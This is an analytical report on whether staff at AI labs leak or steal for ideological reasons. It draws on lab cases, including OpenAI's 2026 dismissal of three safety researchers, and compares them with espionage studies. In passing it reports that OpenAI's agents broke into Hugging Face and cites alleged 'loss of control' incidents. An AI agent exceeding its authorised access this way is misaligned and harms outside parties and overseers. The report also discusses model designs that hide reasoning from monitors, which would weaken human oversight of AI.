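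Sharing a security memo with directors should not count as a breach, since overseeing the company is their job. The document he sent to outsiders is harder to judge. If OpenAI's rules forbade sending it, he made an unauthorised disclosure, though by his account it did little harm. He sent it to researchers rather than a rival or a newspaper, and no one has alleged that he took money. These facts suggest that he wanted to improve the company's safety plans, or was simply asking for comments, as researchers often do.

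Aschenbrenner held strong beliefs and had voiced them well before his dismissal. One of the strongest was that AI labs should guard their secrets much more closely, which he argued in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in the same month as the interview. An ideological leaker with his views would have had strong reason not to reveal technical secrets. The description of the document also comes from him, and anyone judging the dispute would need to compare the text with OpenAI's rules at the time.

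Izmailov is even harder to classify. He had already left safety work, and Silicon UK's account does not connect the alleged leak to any belief. Little besides his former team suggests that he acted out of concern about safety.

Neither man was accused of giving documents to the press. The unknown person who let the New York Times see OpenAI's internal messages about poor monitoring in 2026 is more likely to have acted out of conscience. The messages supported a safety complaint, and the newspaper does not pay its sources, though the person may also have been angry with a manager.

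### Leaked weights from outside the labs

Two well-known leaks of model weights probably came from people who didn't work for the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and the source appears to have been an approved recipient. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online without permission. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

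Both leakers could count as insiders if the word includes anyone a company has given legitimate access to something valuable. But they are poor evidence about the beliefs of lab staff, because a lab's culture has little influence on people who work elsewhere. The Mistral leaker was an insider at the customer, which may not have been an AI developer.

An open-source advocate might leak weights, but so might someone who wanted to have fun or impress strangers. The harm was probably modest. Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as an old one that the company had distributed quite openly, and Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023.

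In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into some internal systems, including the company's main code repository, according to NDTV. They told OpenAI what they had found. They had no authorised access, so they were not insiders under either a broad or a narrow definition, but outsiders like them can sometimes reach the same material as a disloyal employee.

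### The count

The table gives each case's best-supported motive. "Disputed" in the second column means that the parties disagree about whether the person broke the rules.

| Case | Act | Access | Harm | Legal or employment status | Best-supported motive | Confidence in motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Theft | AI data-centre systems | Loss of trade secrets | Convicted of trade-secret theft; appealing | Money and career | High |
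| Xuechen Li, xAI, 2025 | Alleged theft | Work on Grok | Possible loss of secrets to a rival | Civil suit | Career | Medium |
| Intern, ByteDance, 2024 | Alleged sabotage | Research training | Disruption of a research project | Dismissed; civil suit | Grievance | Low |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged secret recording | OpenAI offices, but not the room | Possible exposure of confidential meetings | Dismissed; pleaded not guilty | Not established | None |
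| Grok change, xAI, February 2025 | Unauthorised change to prompt | Grok's prompt | Biased answers | No known charge | Loyalty to the company | Low |
| Grok change, xAI, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to prompt | Grok's prompt | Political claims in unrelated answers | No known charge | Unknown; political belief is possible | Low |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Disputed disclosure | Safety research | Little, on his account | Dismissed | Concern about safety | Low |
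| Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Alleged disclosure | Research | Unknown | Dismissed | Unknown | None |
| Source of messages in the New York Times, OpenAI, 2026 | Probable disclosure | Internal messages | Embarrassment | Unidentified | Concern about safety | Low |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Disputed | Safety research | Disputed | Dismissed | Disputed | Low |
| LLaMA leak, Meta, 2023 | Release of weights | Probably an approved outside recipient | Loss of control over the model | Unidentified | Unknown | None |
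| Mistral leak, 2024 | Release of weights | Customer with early access | Loss of control over an old model | No known charge | Unknown | Low |

None of the twelve cases is confirmed to involve a lab employee taking weights or sabotaging a model for ideological reasons. Such a case may still have occurred, since the list is selective and a company may prefer to deal with a theft quietly.

The totals by motive depend on how many kinds of act count. Each row below includes the cases in the row above it, and the dismissal of the three researchers counts as one case:

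| Which acts count | Cases | Money or career | Grievance | Loyalty to the company | Conviction | Unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or sabotage by staff, proven in court | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also alleged theft, sabotage and secret recording, and the Grok changes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Also proven, alleged and disputed disclosures by staff | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
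| Also leaks by outside recipients | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The only case under the narrow definition is Ding's, and he acted for money. Including disclosures adds two cases that appear ideological, but both are doubtful because Aschenbrenner may have broken no rule and the Times's source is unknown. Counting both therefore favors the claim. If the four unknown or disputed cases among the ten involving staff were also ideological, the total would rise from two to six. It could fall to zero if Aschenbrenner was following normal practice and the Times's source was acting on a grudge.

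Journalists regularly report on internal documents from AI companies, and some of their sources presumably act on principle. Adding every such leak to the list could make principle the most common motive, even though the only person on the list whom a court has convicted stole for commercial gain.

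## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. All three worked on safety and had recently voiced alarm in public. If they passed secrets to an ally outside the company because they thought its models were dangerous, theirs would be the clearest known case of ideologically motivated insiders. They may instead have been doing authorised work under unclear rules, in which case the dismissals would be evidence about how OpenAI deals with outsiders and would have little to do with belief.

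### A dispute over hidden reasoning

Since late 2024 OpenAI has built "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can read these steps, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is misbehaving. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve researchers' ability to do this. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

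A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

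By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy. OpenAI doesn't mention any such authorisation in its published statements.

### METR's inquiry

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company agreed to let METR examine the incident. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact. In a September letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that the investigators had only six days of supervised access.

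METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. He was now both a campaigner against opaque designs and an investigator working with OpenAI's permission, so an employee could be allowed to discuss one subject with him but not another. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that the company had not approved.

### The leak investigation

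On 1 September, days after METR published its findings, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that supposedly made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also said publicly that he worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI told employees that it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several of them, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed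 them. The Journal broke the news on 1 October.

For the suspicion to be right, someone at OpenAI must have told Greenblatt a secret and Greenblatt must have passed it to a reporter. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Even if Greenblatt is telling the truth, one of the three could have told him confidential information. In its published statements, OpenAI does not accuse any of the four of being The Information's source. METR has since hired Greenblatt, which suggests that it trusts him but does not show what was in the chats.

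### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, which AFP reported in The Standard, OpenAI said that three people had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which the company's research leaders said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

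OpenAI later added that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to an NPR report on KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But the company has not published its findings or specified which rules they broke, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (*OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*).

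This vagueness may be innocent, since employers usually keep personnel matters private and describing a leaked design would repeat the leak. thezvi accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons it could not share, but found that most outside commentators believed the researchers. These commentators distrusted OpenAI partly because of earlier disputes, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. OpenAI's past conduct is a reason to want proof from the company, but it doesn't show what happened this time.

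### Three people, three explanations

OpenAI's statements treat the researchers as a group, but each describes a different conversation with the company:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
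| Mikita Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared company intellectual property | As for Korbak |
| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, and opened one sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang had access to the mailbox because she had once needed it for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to end the access nearly a year before her dismissal. She also says that when she opened the sensitive message in September, she reported it immediately and showed it to nobody. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of breaking rules on "accessing" information as well as handling it, which seems to fit her case. But the company later said it had no problem with the access, so its complaint against her is unclear.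 It may have objected to something she did with the information, or to something unrelated to the mailbox.

Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. All three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

### Ideological insiders or unclear rules

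If the three were ideological insiders, they would have given Greenblatt design details he had no right to see, because they thought OpenAI was about to make its models impossible to monitor. They had a motive and a sympathetic contact, and at least two of them used auto-deleting chats. Korbak's belief that METR needed more access could also have led him to give it more than the company had agreed to. If OpenAI is right that there were several violations, an innocent mistake is less likely.

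Alternatively, the researchers may have done their jobs and later been judged by a standard nobody had explained. Korbak had to talk to METR, and Greenblatt was working for METR. Balesni took his proposal to a director and a senior executive, which he would be unlikely to do if he were planning a secret disclosure. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they acted "within the working norms of the time". A team can have a norm of chatting on Signal while a written policy forbids it, so the researchers could be right about the norm and OpenAI about the policy.

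The same belief also gives reasons for and against leaking the design. Publicity might shame OpenAI into dropping an opaque technique, but news that the technique works might encourage rivals to copy it. Someone who feared a race to adopt it would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

Neither explanation fits Wang well, based on the public facts. Her mailbox access had nothing to do with outside evaluators, and nobody has said publicly that she passed on what she read. The researchers favour another explanation, that OpenAI used the policy violations as a pretext to punish them for pressing the company on safety. Ordinary carelessness is also possible, and the explanation may differ from one researcher to the next.

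Several facts would help to decide:

| Fact | What is public | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers told Greenblatt and METR | Only their denial that any of it was confidential | Unreleased design details would point to a breach; general arguments or permitted logs would not |
| What OpenAI authorised Balesni to discuss | His account only | A narrow permission would make an unauthorised disclosure more likely |
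| OpenAI's rules on outside contacts that summer | Signal was not approved; the rest is unpublished | Clear written rules would weaken the researchers' defence |
| What happened to colleagues who acted in the same way | Investigators questioned other people, but the outcome is unknown | Leniency towards them would suggest that the three did something worse, or that OpenAI singled them out |
| The other violations OpenAI alleges | Only that they exist | Repeated, deliberate disclosures would be hard to blame on confusion |
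| The source of The Information's article | Not public | An unrelated source would remove the original suspicion |
| Payment or a job offer from a rival | Nobody has alleged either | If there was a breach, this makes money a less likely motive |

The contents of the messages matter most, but automatic deletion may have destroyed them. Losing them hurts both sides, because they could equally have supported or weakened the case against the researchers. OpenAI could publish its rules on outside contacts without revealing technical secrets.

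Proof of a disclosure would not establish the motive for it. If Balesni misjudged how much he had to remove from a document, he would have made an unauthorised disclosure without being an ideological insider. He would be one only if he knew he was disclosing too much and did so because of his beliefs.

### What their public views can show

The three researchers' opinions have attracted a lot of attention because they seem to supply a motive. Balesni's estimate of the extinction risk, Korbak's complaints about OpenAI and Wang's warning about the speed of development are what one would expect from someone who leaked a design out of conviction, but also from someone OpenAI assigned to work with outside safety researchers. People who worry about AI are the most likely to choose that work.

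Suppose that 90% of people who would leak for safety's sake hold such views openly, and so do 80% of staff who work closely with outside evaluators. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would then put the chance of an ideological leak at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The percentages are invented, but any two similar figures give nearly the same result. The same reasoning applies to disappearing messages if most people in the field use them.

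The three researchers' views also don't establish that OpenAI punished them for speaking out. Hundreds of their colleagues, including the chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so OpenAI tolerated employees voicing a good deal of worry in public. It could still have objected to these three because they were pressing it about a commercially valuable design rather than a distant policy question.

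### The open letter and the chilling effect

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety and oversight bodies. They asked the company to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, let its safety researchers keep talking to the wider field, and set out how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the main recommendations. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and that clear rules would be a better test of its sincerity.

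The letter also warned that the dismissals had made the researchers' former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later told the Journal that staff were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the dismissals would discourage any employee dissent. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the dismissed researchers and other former staff, not from current employees. thezvi noticed that current employees had not commented on the case. They may have been afraid, or following ordinary legal advice not to discuss a colleague's dismissal.

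Any chilling effect would probably reduce open contacts more than secret ones. An employee who talks to evaluators under her own name can lose her job for misunderstanding a rule, while someone who leaks anonymously is already trying to avoid being caught. Vague rules could therefore discourage legitimate criticism without preventing many breaches.

### New rules for outside evaluators

Two weeks after the dismissals became public, Anthropic announced more explicit arrangements with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR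 researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, but METR may challenge them in public.

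Under rules like these, Korbak could have discussed most of the agents' logs with METR but not the design of an unreleased model. It is less clear whether the rules would have allowed Balesni's proposal. It was a general argument against building models that hide their reasoning, but explaining why the problem was urgent might have required some description of what OpenAI was building. Better rules would therefore have narrowed the dispute but not ended it. The rules described here also belong to a different company, so they don't show what OpenAI's staff understood in the summer.

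OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but so far it hasn't. The terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's, though. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

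If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Head Topics, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objecting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen. An employee dealing with Apollo now has clearer rules about what is allowed, but less freedom to raise a worry privately.

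### Congress and the courts

Greg Casar, the congressman who had complained about METR's limited access, said on the day the news broke that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent the company 11 sets of questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups. The answers would fill some of the largest gaps in the record, although the lawmakers had already called the three "apparent whistleblowers".

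They asked for a reply by 13 November. No reply appears to have become public, and neither does any lawsuit by the researchers. Individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter, but House committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", and on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Bonta doesn't mention the dismissals in those remarks. If the researchers sued, they might struggle to rely on the state's whistleblower law, which protects reports to officials and managers but may not cover a conversation with an outside evaluator.

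## Comparison with defence and intelligence

Part C of the claim is that AI labs have a higher rate of ideological insiders than other mission-driven workplaces. Defence and intelligence agencies offer the best data for testing it, because governments have prosecuted spies and leakers for decades and paid researchers to study the cases. Many people join these agencies out of patriotism, so belief in the mission is common there too.

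### Motives in the known cases

The longest record comes from PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department founded after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been spying for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the centre's database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, which draws on news reports, biographies and other published sources. Courts convicted most of them, and the rest include people who defected or killed themselves before trial.

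Coders chose one main motive for each person, which was either the only motive or the strongest of several:

| Main motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
| Other | 11 | 9 | 8 | 28 (13%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years, unpaid, because they admired its revolution. Their ideology led them to serve a foreign government, whereas a safety pessimist or an open-source advocate objects to how the employer does its own work. Herbig's scheme has no category for people who act on conscience about the job itself. Only seven of the 209 faced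 prosecution for leaks, so the 25% probably includes few such people.

In Herbig's study of espionage, the share of people with divided loyalties doubled between the 1980s and the latest period. Herbig suggests that travel and the internet have made foreign ties easier to keep up, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. The study also used a wider definition of espionage than before, including leaks, export violations and unregistered foreign agents, which could raise the share even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

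Herbig acknowledges that judging motives was subjective. The coders couldn't interview the offenders, and offenders tend to describe their past intentions generously after an arrest. A lack of payment doesn't reliably show that someone acted on principle. Of the 94 people known to have received nothing, the authorities caught 46 before they could hand anything over, and only 24 acted out of ideology or divided loyalties.

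*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) presents a newer dataset from the same centre. It covers 83 people arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 for taking Defense Department material. Two researchers coded each case separately, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. The coding allowed several motives per person and had a separate category for ideology, which included opposition to a government policy. Of the 79 people with a known motive, 40 acted at least partly for money, 25 for ideology and nine out of divided loyalty.

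Their example of an ideological case is Thomas Drake, who leaked information because he opposed domestic spying by the National Security Agency. Herbig left Drake out because prosecutors dropped the espionage charges and he pleaded guilty only to misusing a computer. Small differences in inclusion rules can therefore determine whether a study counts a leak motivated by conscience.

The main British source is the Insider Data Collection Study, which the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) published in 2013. It examined more than 120 cases from government and business. Money was the main motive in 47% of them, ideology in 20%, a desire for recognition in 14%, loyalty to friends, family or country in 14%, and revenge in 6%. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* defines insiders about as broadly as Martin and Mercer do, so the British figures can include ordinary fraud and cover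 a much wider group than the spies Herbig studied.

Ideology or divided loyalty was a motive in roughly a fifth to two-fifths of known cases, depending on the study. Like the critical-path studies, these figures cover only offenders, so we can't tell from them how often believers offend.

### Cases per clearance holder

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. Of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group, 37 held one when they began spying or leaking. The number of Americans with clearances was roughly 3 million in the mid-1990s, passed 5 million in 2013 and fell to about 4.2 million in 2015. Taking 4 million as a rough average for the 26 years from 1990 to 2015 gives

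37 ÷ (26 × 4,000,000) ≈ 0.36 cases per million people a year,

or 0.0036 per 10,000. An average of 3 million would raise the result to 0.47 per million.

The rate for ideological cases is lower. Of the 67 people in the whole group, 24 acted mainly out of divided loyalties. If the same proportion applies to the 37 with clearances, about 13 of them did, a rate of 0.13 per million a year. Even that may be too high, because the 67 include several Cuban agents who never held a clearance and presumably acted out of loyalty to Cuba.

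The true rates are higher than these because some cases go undetected. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an Army arsenal, gave Israel classified documents from 1979 to 1985, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 2008. Some people who began spying after 2000 may be equally hard to find. *Monitoring and assessment*, from CPNI's successor NPSA, reports that in some organisations in the British study, one department knew of worrying behaviour but didn't tell the others, so some insiders went undetected for longer. Employers also don't report some insiders they catch, and the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* lists lack of evidence, limited damage and fear of bad publicity as reasons.

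The undercount is probably worst for leaks. Between 2005 and 2009, according to Herbig, the Justice Department received 153 referrals about leaks. It opened 26 cases, identified 14 suspects and indicted none of them. With the same 4 million clearance holders, the referrals come to

153 ÷ (5 × 4,000,000) ≈ 7.7 per million people a year,

which is more than 20 times the rate of known offenders. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one person can be behind several leaks and officials sometimes leak with their superiors' approval. But leaking is the breach a person of conscience is most likely to commit, so a rate based mainly on convictions misses many of the people whom part C is about.

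The largest frontier labs employ roughly 25,000 people between them, which makes 125,000 person-years over five years. At the clearance holders' ideological rate, the expected number of cases in that time is about 0.016. If lab staff were ten times as likely to become ideological insiders, it would still be 0.16. The absence of a confirmed ideological theft at a lab is therefore weak evidence against part C. Linwei Ding's theft from Google is one case, which is more than expected at the overall rate, but he acted for money, and a single case can't support an estimate.

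### The Manhattan Project

The 4 million clearance holders include clerks, mechanics and many others who rarely see anything a spy would want. Los Alamos is a closer parallel to an AI lab. American and British scientists designed the first atomic bombs at this secret laboratory in New Mexico between 1943 and 1945. Many of them held strong political views and thought their work might decide the war.

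At least four people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and two soldiers with technical jobs, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. All four had communist or left-wing sympathies. If the laboratory had an average of 4,000 workers over two and a half years, the rate was

4 ÷ (4,000 × 2.5) = 4 per 10,000 people a year.

That is more than 1,000 times the rate among recent clearance holders. At the higher rate, the AI labs' 25,000 employees would produce ten ideological insiders a year.

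Los Alamos is an extreme case, because few places have ever been so valuable to a foreign intelligence service. It is also unusually well documented. American codebreakers read some Soviet cables from the period, and some Soviet records later became available. Even so, Hall's role became widely known only in the mid-1990s, and Seborer's in 2019. If AI labs had a similar problem, the public might not know about it yet.

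Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. The British security service had a report that he was a communist, but it came from a Nazi official, and Britain needed physicists. He began work on British bomb research in 1941 and within months offered information to Soviet intelligence through another German communist. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and in 1945 gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence.

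Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard, where he had belonged to left-wing student groups. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he approached Soviet representatives on his own initiative, with help from a communist college friend. He said decades later that he had feared what an American monopoly on atomic weapons might lead to. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

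Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and resigned at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. In a 1985 account, he recalled that security officers had confronted him with a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviets. He showed them that most of it was false, and they let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

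Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to start the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he worked at its Chicago laboratory. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. When he later asked to publish it, the Army told him the text was secret, and he complied. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, distrusted Szilard so much that he had earlier tried to have him interned.

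Sympathy for the Soviet Union before joining the Manhattan Project better explains why some scientists became spies and others objectors than strength of conviction does. The objectors had strong convictions too. Rotblat left the project, and Szilard kept objecting even though its head wanted him detained. Fuchs was already committed to the Communist Party when he joined, and both he and Hall could reach Soviet intelligence through a communist friend. The content of the scientists' beliefs also mattered. Giving the design to another government served Hall's aim of ending the American monopoly, but it would not have served Szilard's aim of stopping the United States from using the bomb on Japan.

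But earlier communist sympathies were far from enough to make someone a spy. Many physicists in the 1930s had communist friends or supported communist causes. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had many such ties, and his brother Frank, who also worked on the project, was a former party member. Decades of investigation have not established that either of them spied. Rejecting everyone with Fuchs's sympathies would also have excluded many loyal scientists.

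A safety pessimist at an AI lab resembles Rotblat and Szilard because all three want to restrain a technology, and giving it to someone else would make matters worse. Hall's reasoning is closer to that of an open-source advocate who thinks no single company or country should control the most powerful models.

### Convictions formed on the job

Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden seem to have formed the convictions behind their leaks largely through their work. Manning was 22 and stationed in Iraq when she gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 classified documents. Herbig writes that Manning became disillusioned after a supervisor showed no interest in evidence of corruption in the Iraqi police. A video of an American helicopter crew shooting people, including two Reuters journalists, also shocked her. There were influences outside her job too, including a group of hackers in Boston who believed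 information should be free, and she was in great personal distress.

A military court convicted Manning under the Espionage Act but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. It sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

Snowden worked for the CIA and then for contractors at the NSA. According to Herbig, he grew more disillusioned as he saw more of the surveillance that followed the September 2001 attacks. He copied an estimated 1.7 million documents and gave material to journalists in 2013. He later said he had taken his last contracting job to collect more evidence, so he already intended to leak when he joined. Prosecutors charged him with theft and espionage, but he has lived in Russia ever since and has never stood trial.

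People still disagree about whether either of them was a whistleblower. Snowden's supporters point out that he revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court declared illegal in 2015 and Congress then voted to end. His critics reply that he also exposed operations against foreign targets, including the NSA's tracking of Chinese hackers, which had little to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors before the leak. The NSA said it found only one relevant email, in which he asked a legal question.

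Herbig rejects Manning's claim to be a whistleblower, arguing that Manning had "no specific government misconduct in mind". The helicopter video is good evidence against this, since it recorded a particular incident that Manning thought the public should see. Herbig's objection is stronger for the rest of the material, because Manning can't have read all 700,000 documents before releasing them.

American law protects people with clearances who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, but not those who give secrets to the press. Courts don't let people charged under the Espionage Act argue that they acted in the public interest. Both Manning and Snowden therefore committed breaches in the sense used here. Someone can accept that and still think Snowden was right to reveal an illegal programme.

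Matthew Diaz is a less famous example, and his purpose was narrower. He was a Navy lawyer at the Guantánamo Bay prison in 2005, shortly after the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could challenge their detention. The Pentagon wouldn't give the detainees' names to lawyers who wanted to represent them. Diaz printed a list of 551 names, hid it in a valentine and posted it to a civil rights lawyer, who handed it to a court. He spent six months in prison. At his sentencing he still thought the government was treating the detainees illegally, but he admitted that he could have objected in other ways.

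Herbig concludes that five of the seven leakers in the database, including Diaz and Manning, strongly objected to something they had seen at work. Five of the seven also enjoyed being treated as experts, and three people were in both groups. Seven is a very small sample, but conviction seems to be a much more common motive for leaking than for spying, and it tends to come with some vanity.

### How conditions differ

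Several conditions in defence and intelligence work affect how often belief leads to a breach:

| Condition | Defence and intelligence | AI labs | Effect on the labs' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Background investigation before access, repeated later | Ordinary hiring checks, usually less thorough | Somewhat higher |
| Access | Divided into compartments, with serious lapses | Often broad, especially for researchers | Higher |
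| Penalties | Up to ten years for many disclosures; up to life or death for helping a foreign government | Prison mainly for theft; dismissal or a lawsuit for most leaks | Higher |
| Open dissent | Staff can't publicly discuss secret programmes | Staff can criticise the company, within confidentiality rules | Lower |
| Mission | Shared with the state | Set by a company, and sometimes opposed by the state | Uncertain |

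Better vetting would probably help the labs more against planted spies than against ideological insiders. Jaros and colleagues found no evidence in 74 of their 83 cases that the person had chosen the job in order to steal. The British study found deliberate infiltration in only 6% of its cases. A vetting interview about beliefs might have stopped Fuchs, but it would have revealed little about Diaz.

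The difference in access is smaller in practice than under the formal rules. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer won permission for scientists to discuss one another's work because it helped them solve problems faster, and many of them, including Hall, learned the bomb's design. Manning carried rewritable discs into a secure room by labelling them as music. AI labs share information for the same reason as Oppenheimer, and OpenAI has kept most of its code in a single repository. Compartments also can't stop people from remembering what they know. Jaros and colleagues could establish how the information was taken in 45 cases, and in ten of those the person memorised it. This is a particular problem for AI labs because some of their most valuable methods can be described in a few sentences.

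Heavier penalties probably deter some leakers and spies, but they can't explain the whole difference between workplaces. Manning and Diaz both leaked despite the risk of prison. Snowden saw what had happened to Manning, so he left the country before going public. At the labs, where leaking a memo is more likely to get someone fired than imprisoned, people who feel less strongly may be willing to take the risk.

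The labs' main advantage is that their staff can dissent openly. Rotblat had to leave in silence, and Szilard couldn't publish his petition even after the war had ended. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and told millions of people why. An NSA employee who objected to the phone records programme could have resigned, but explaining what she objected to would have been a crime. The labs could lose much of this advantage by enforcing broad confidentiality agreements.

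Fuchs and Hall needed a foreign intelligence service to receive and use what they knew, whereas an open-source advocate with a copy of a model's weights needs only an internet connection to release them. Safety pessimists have no foreign power that shares their cause in the way the Soviet Union shared Fuchs's, so a hostile service would find it harder to recruit them through their beliefs.

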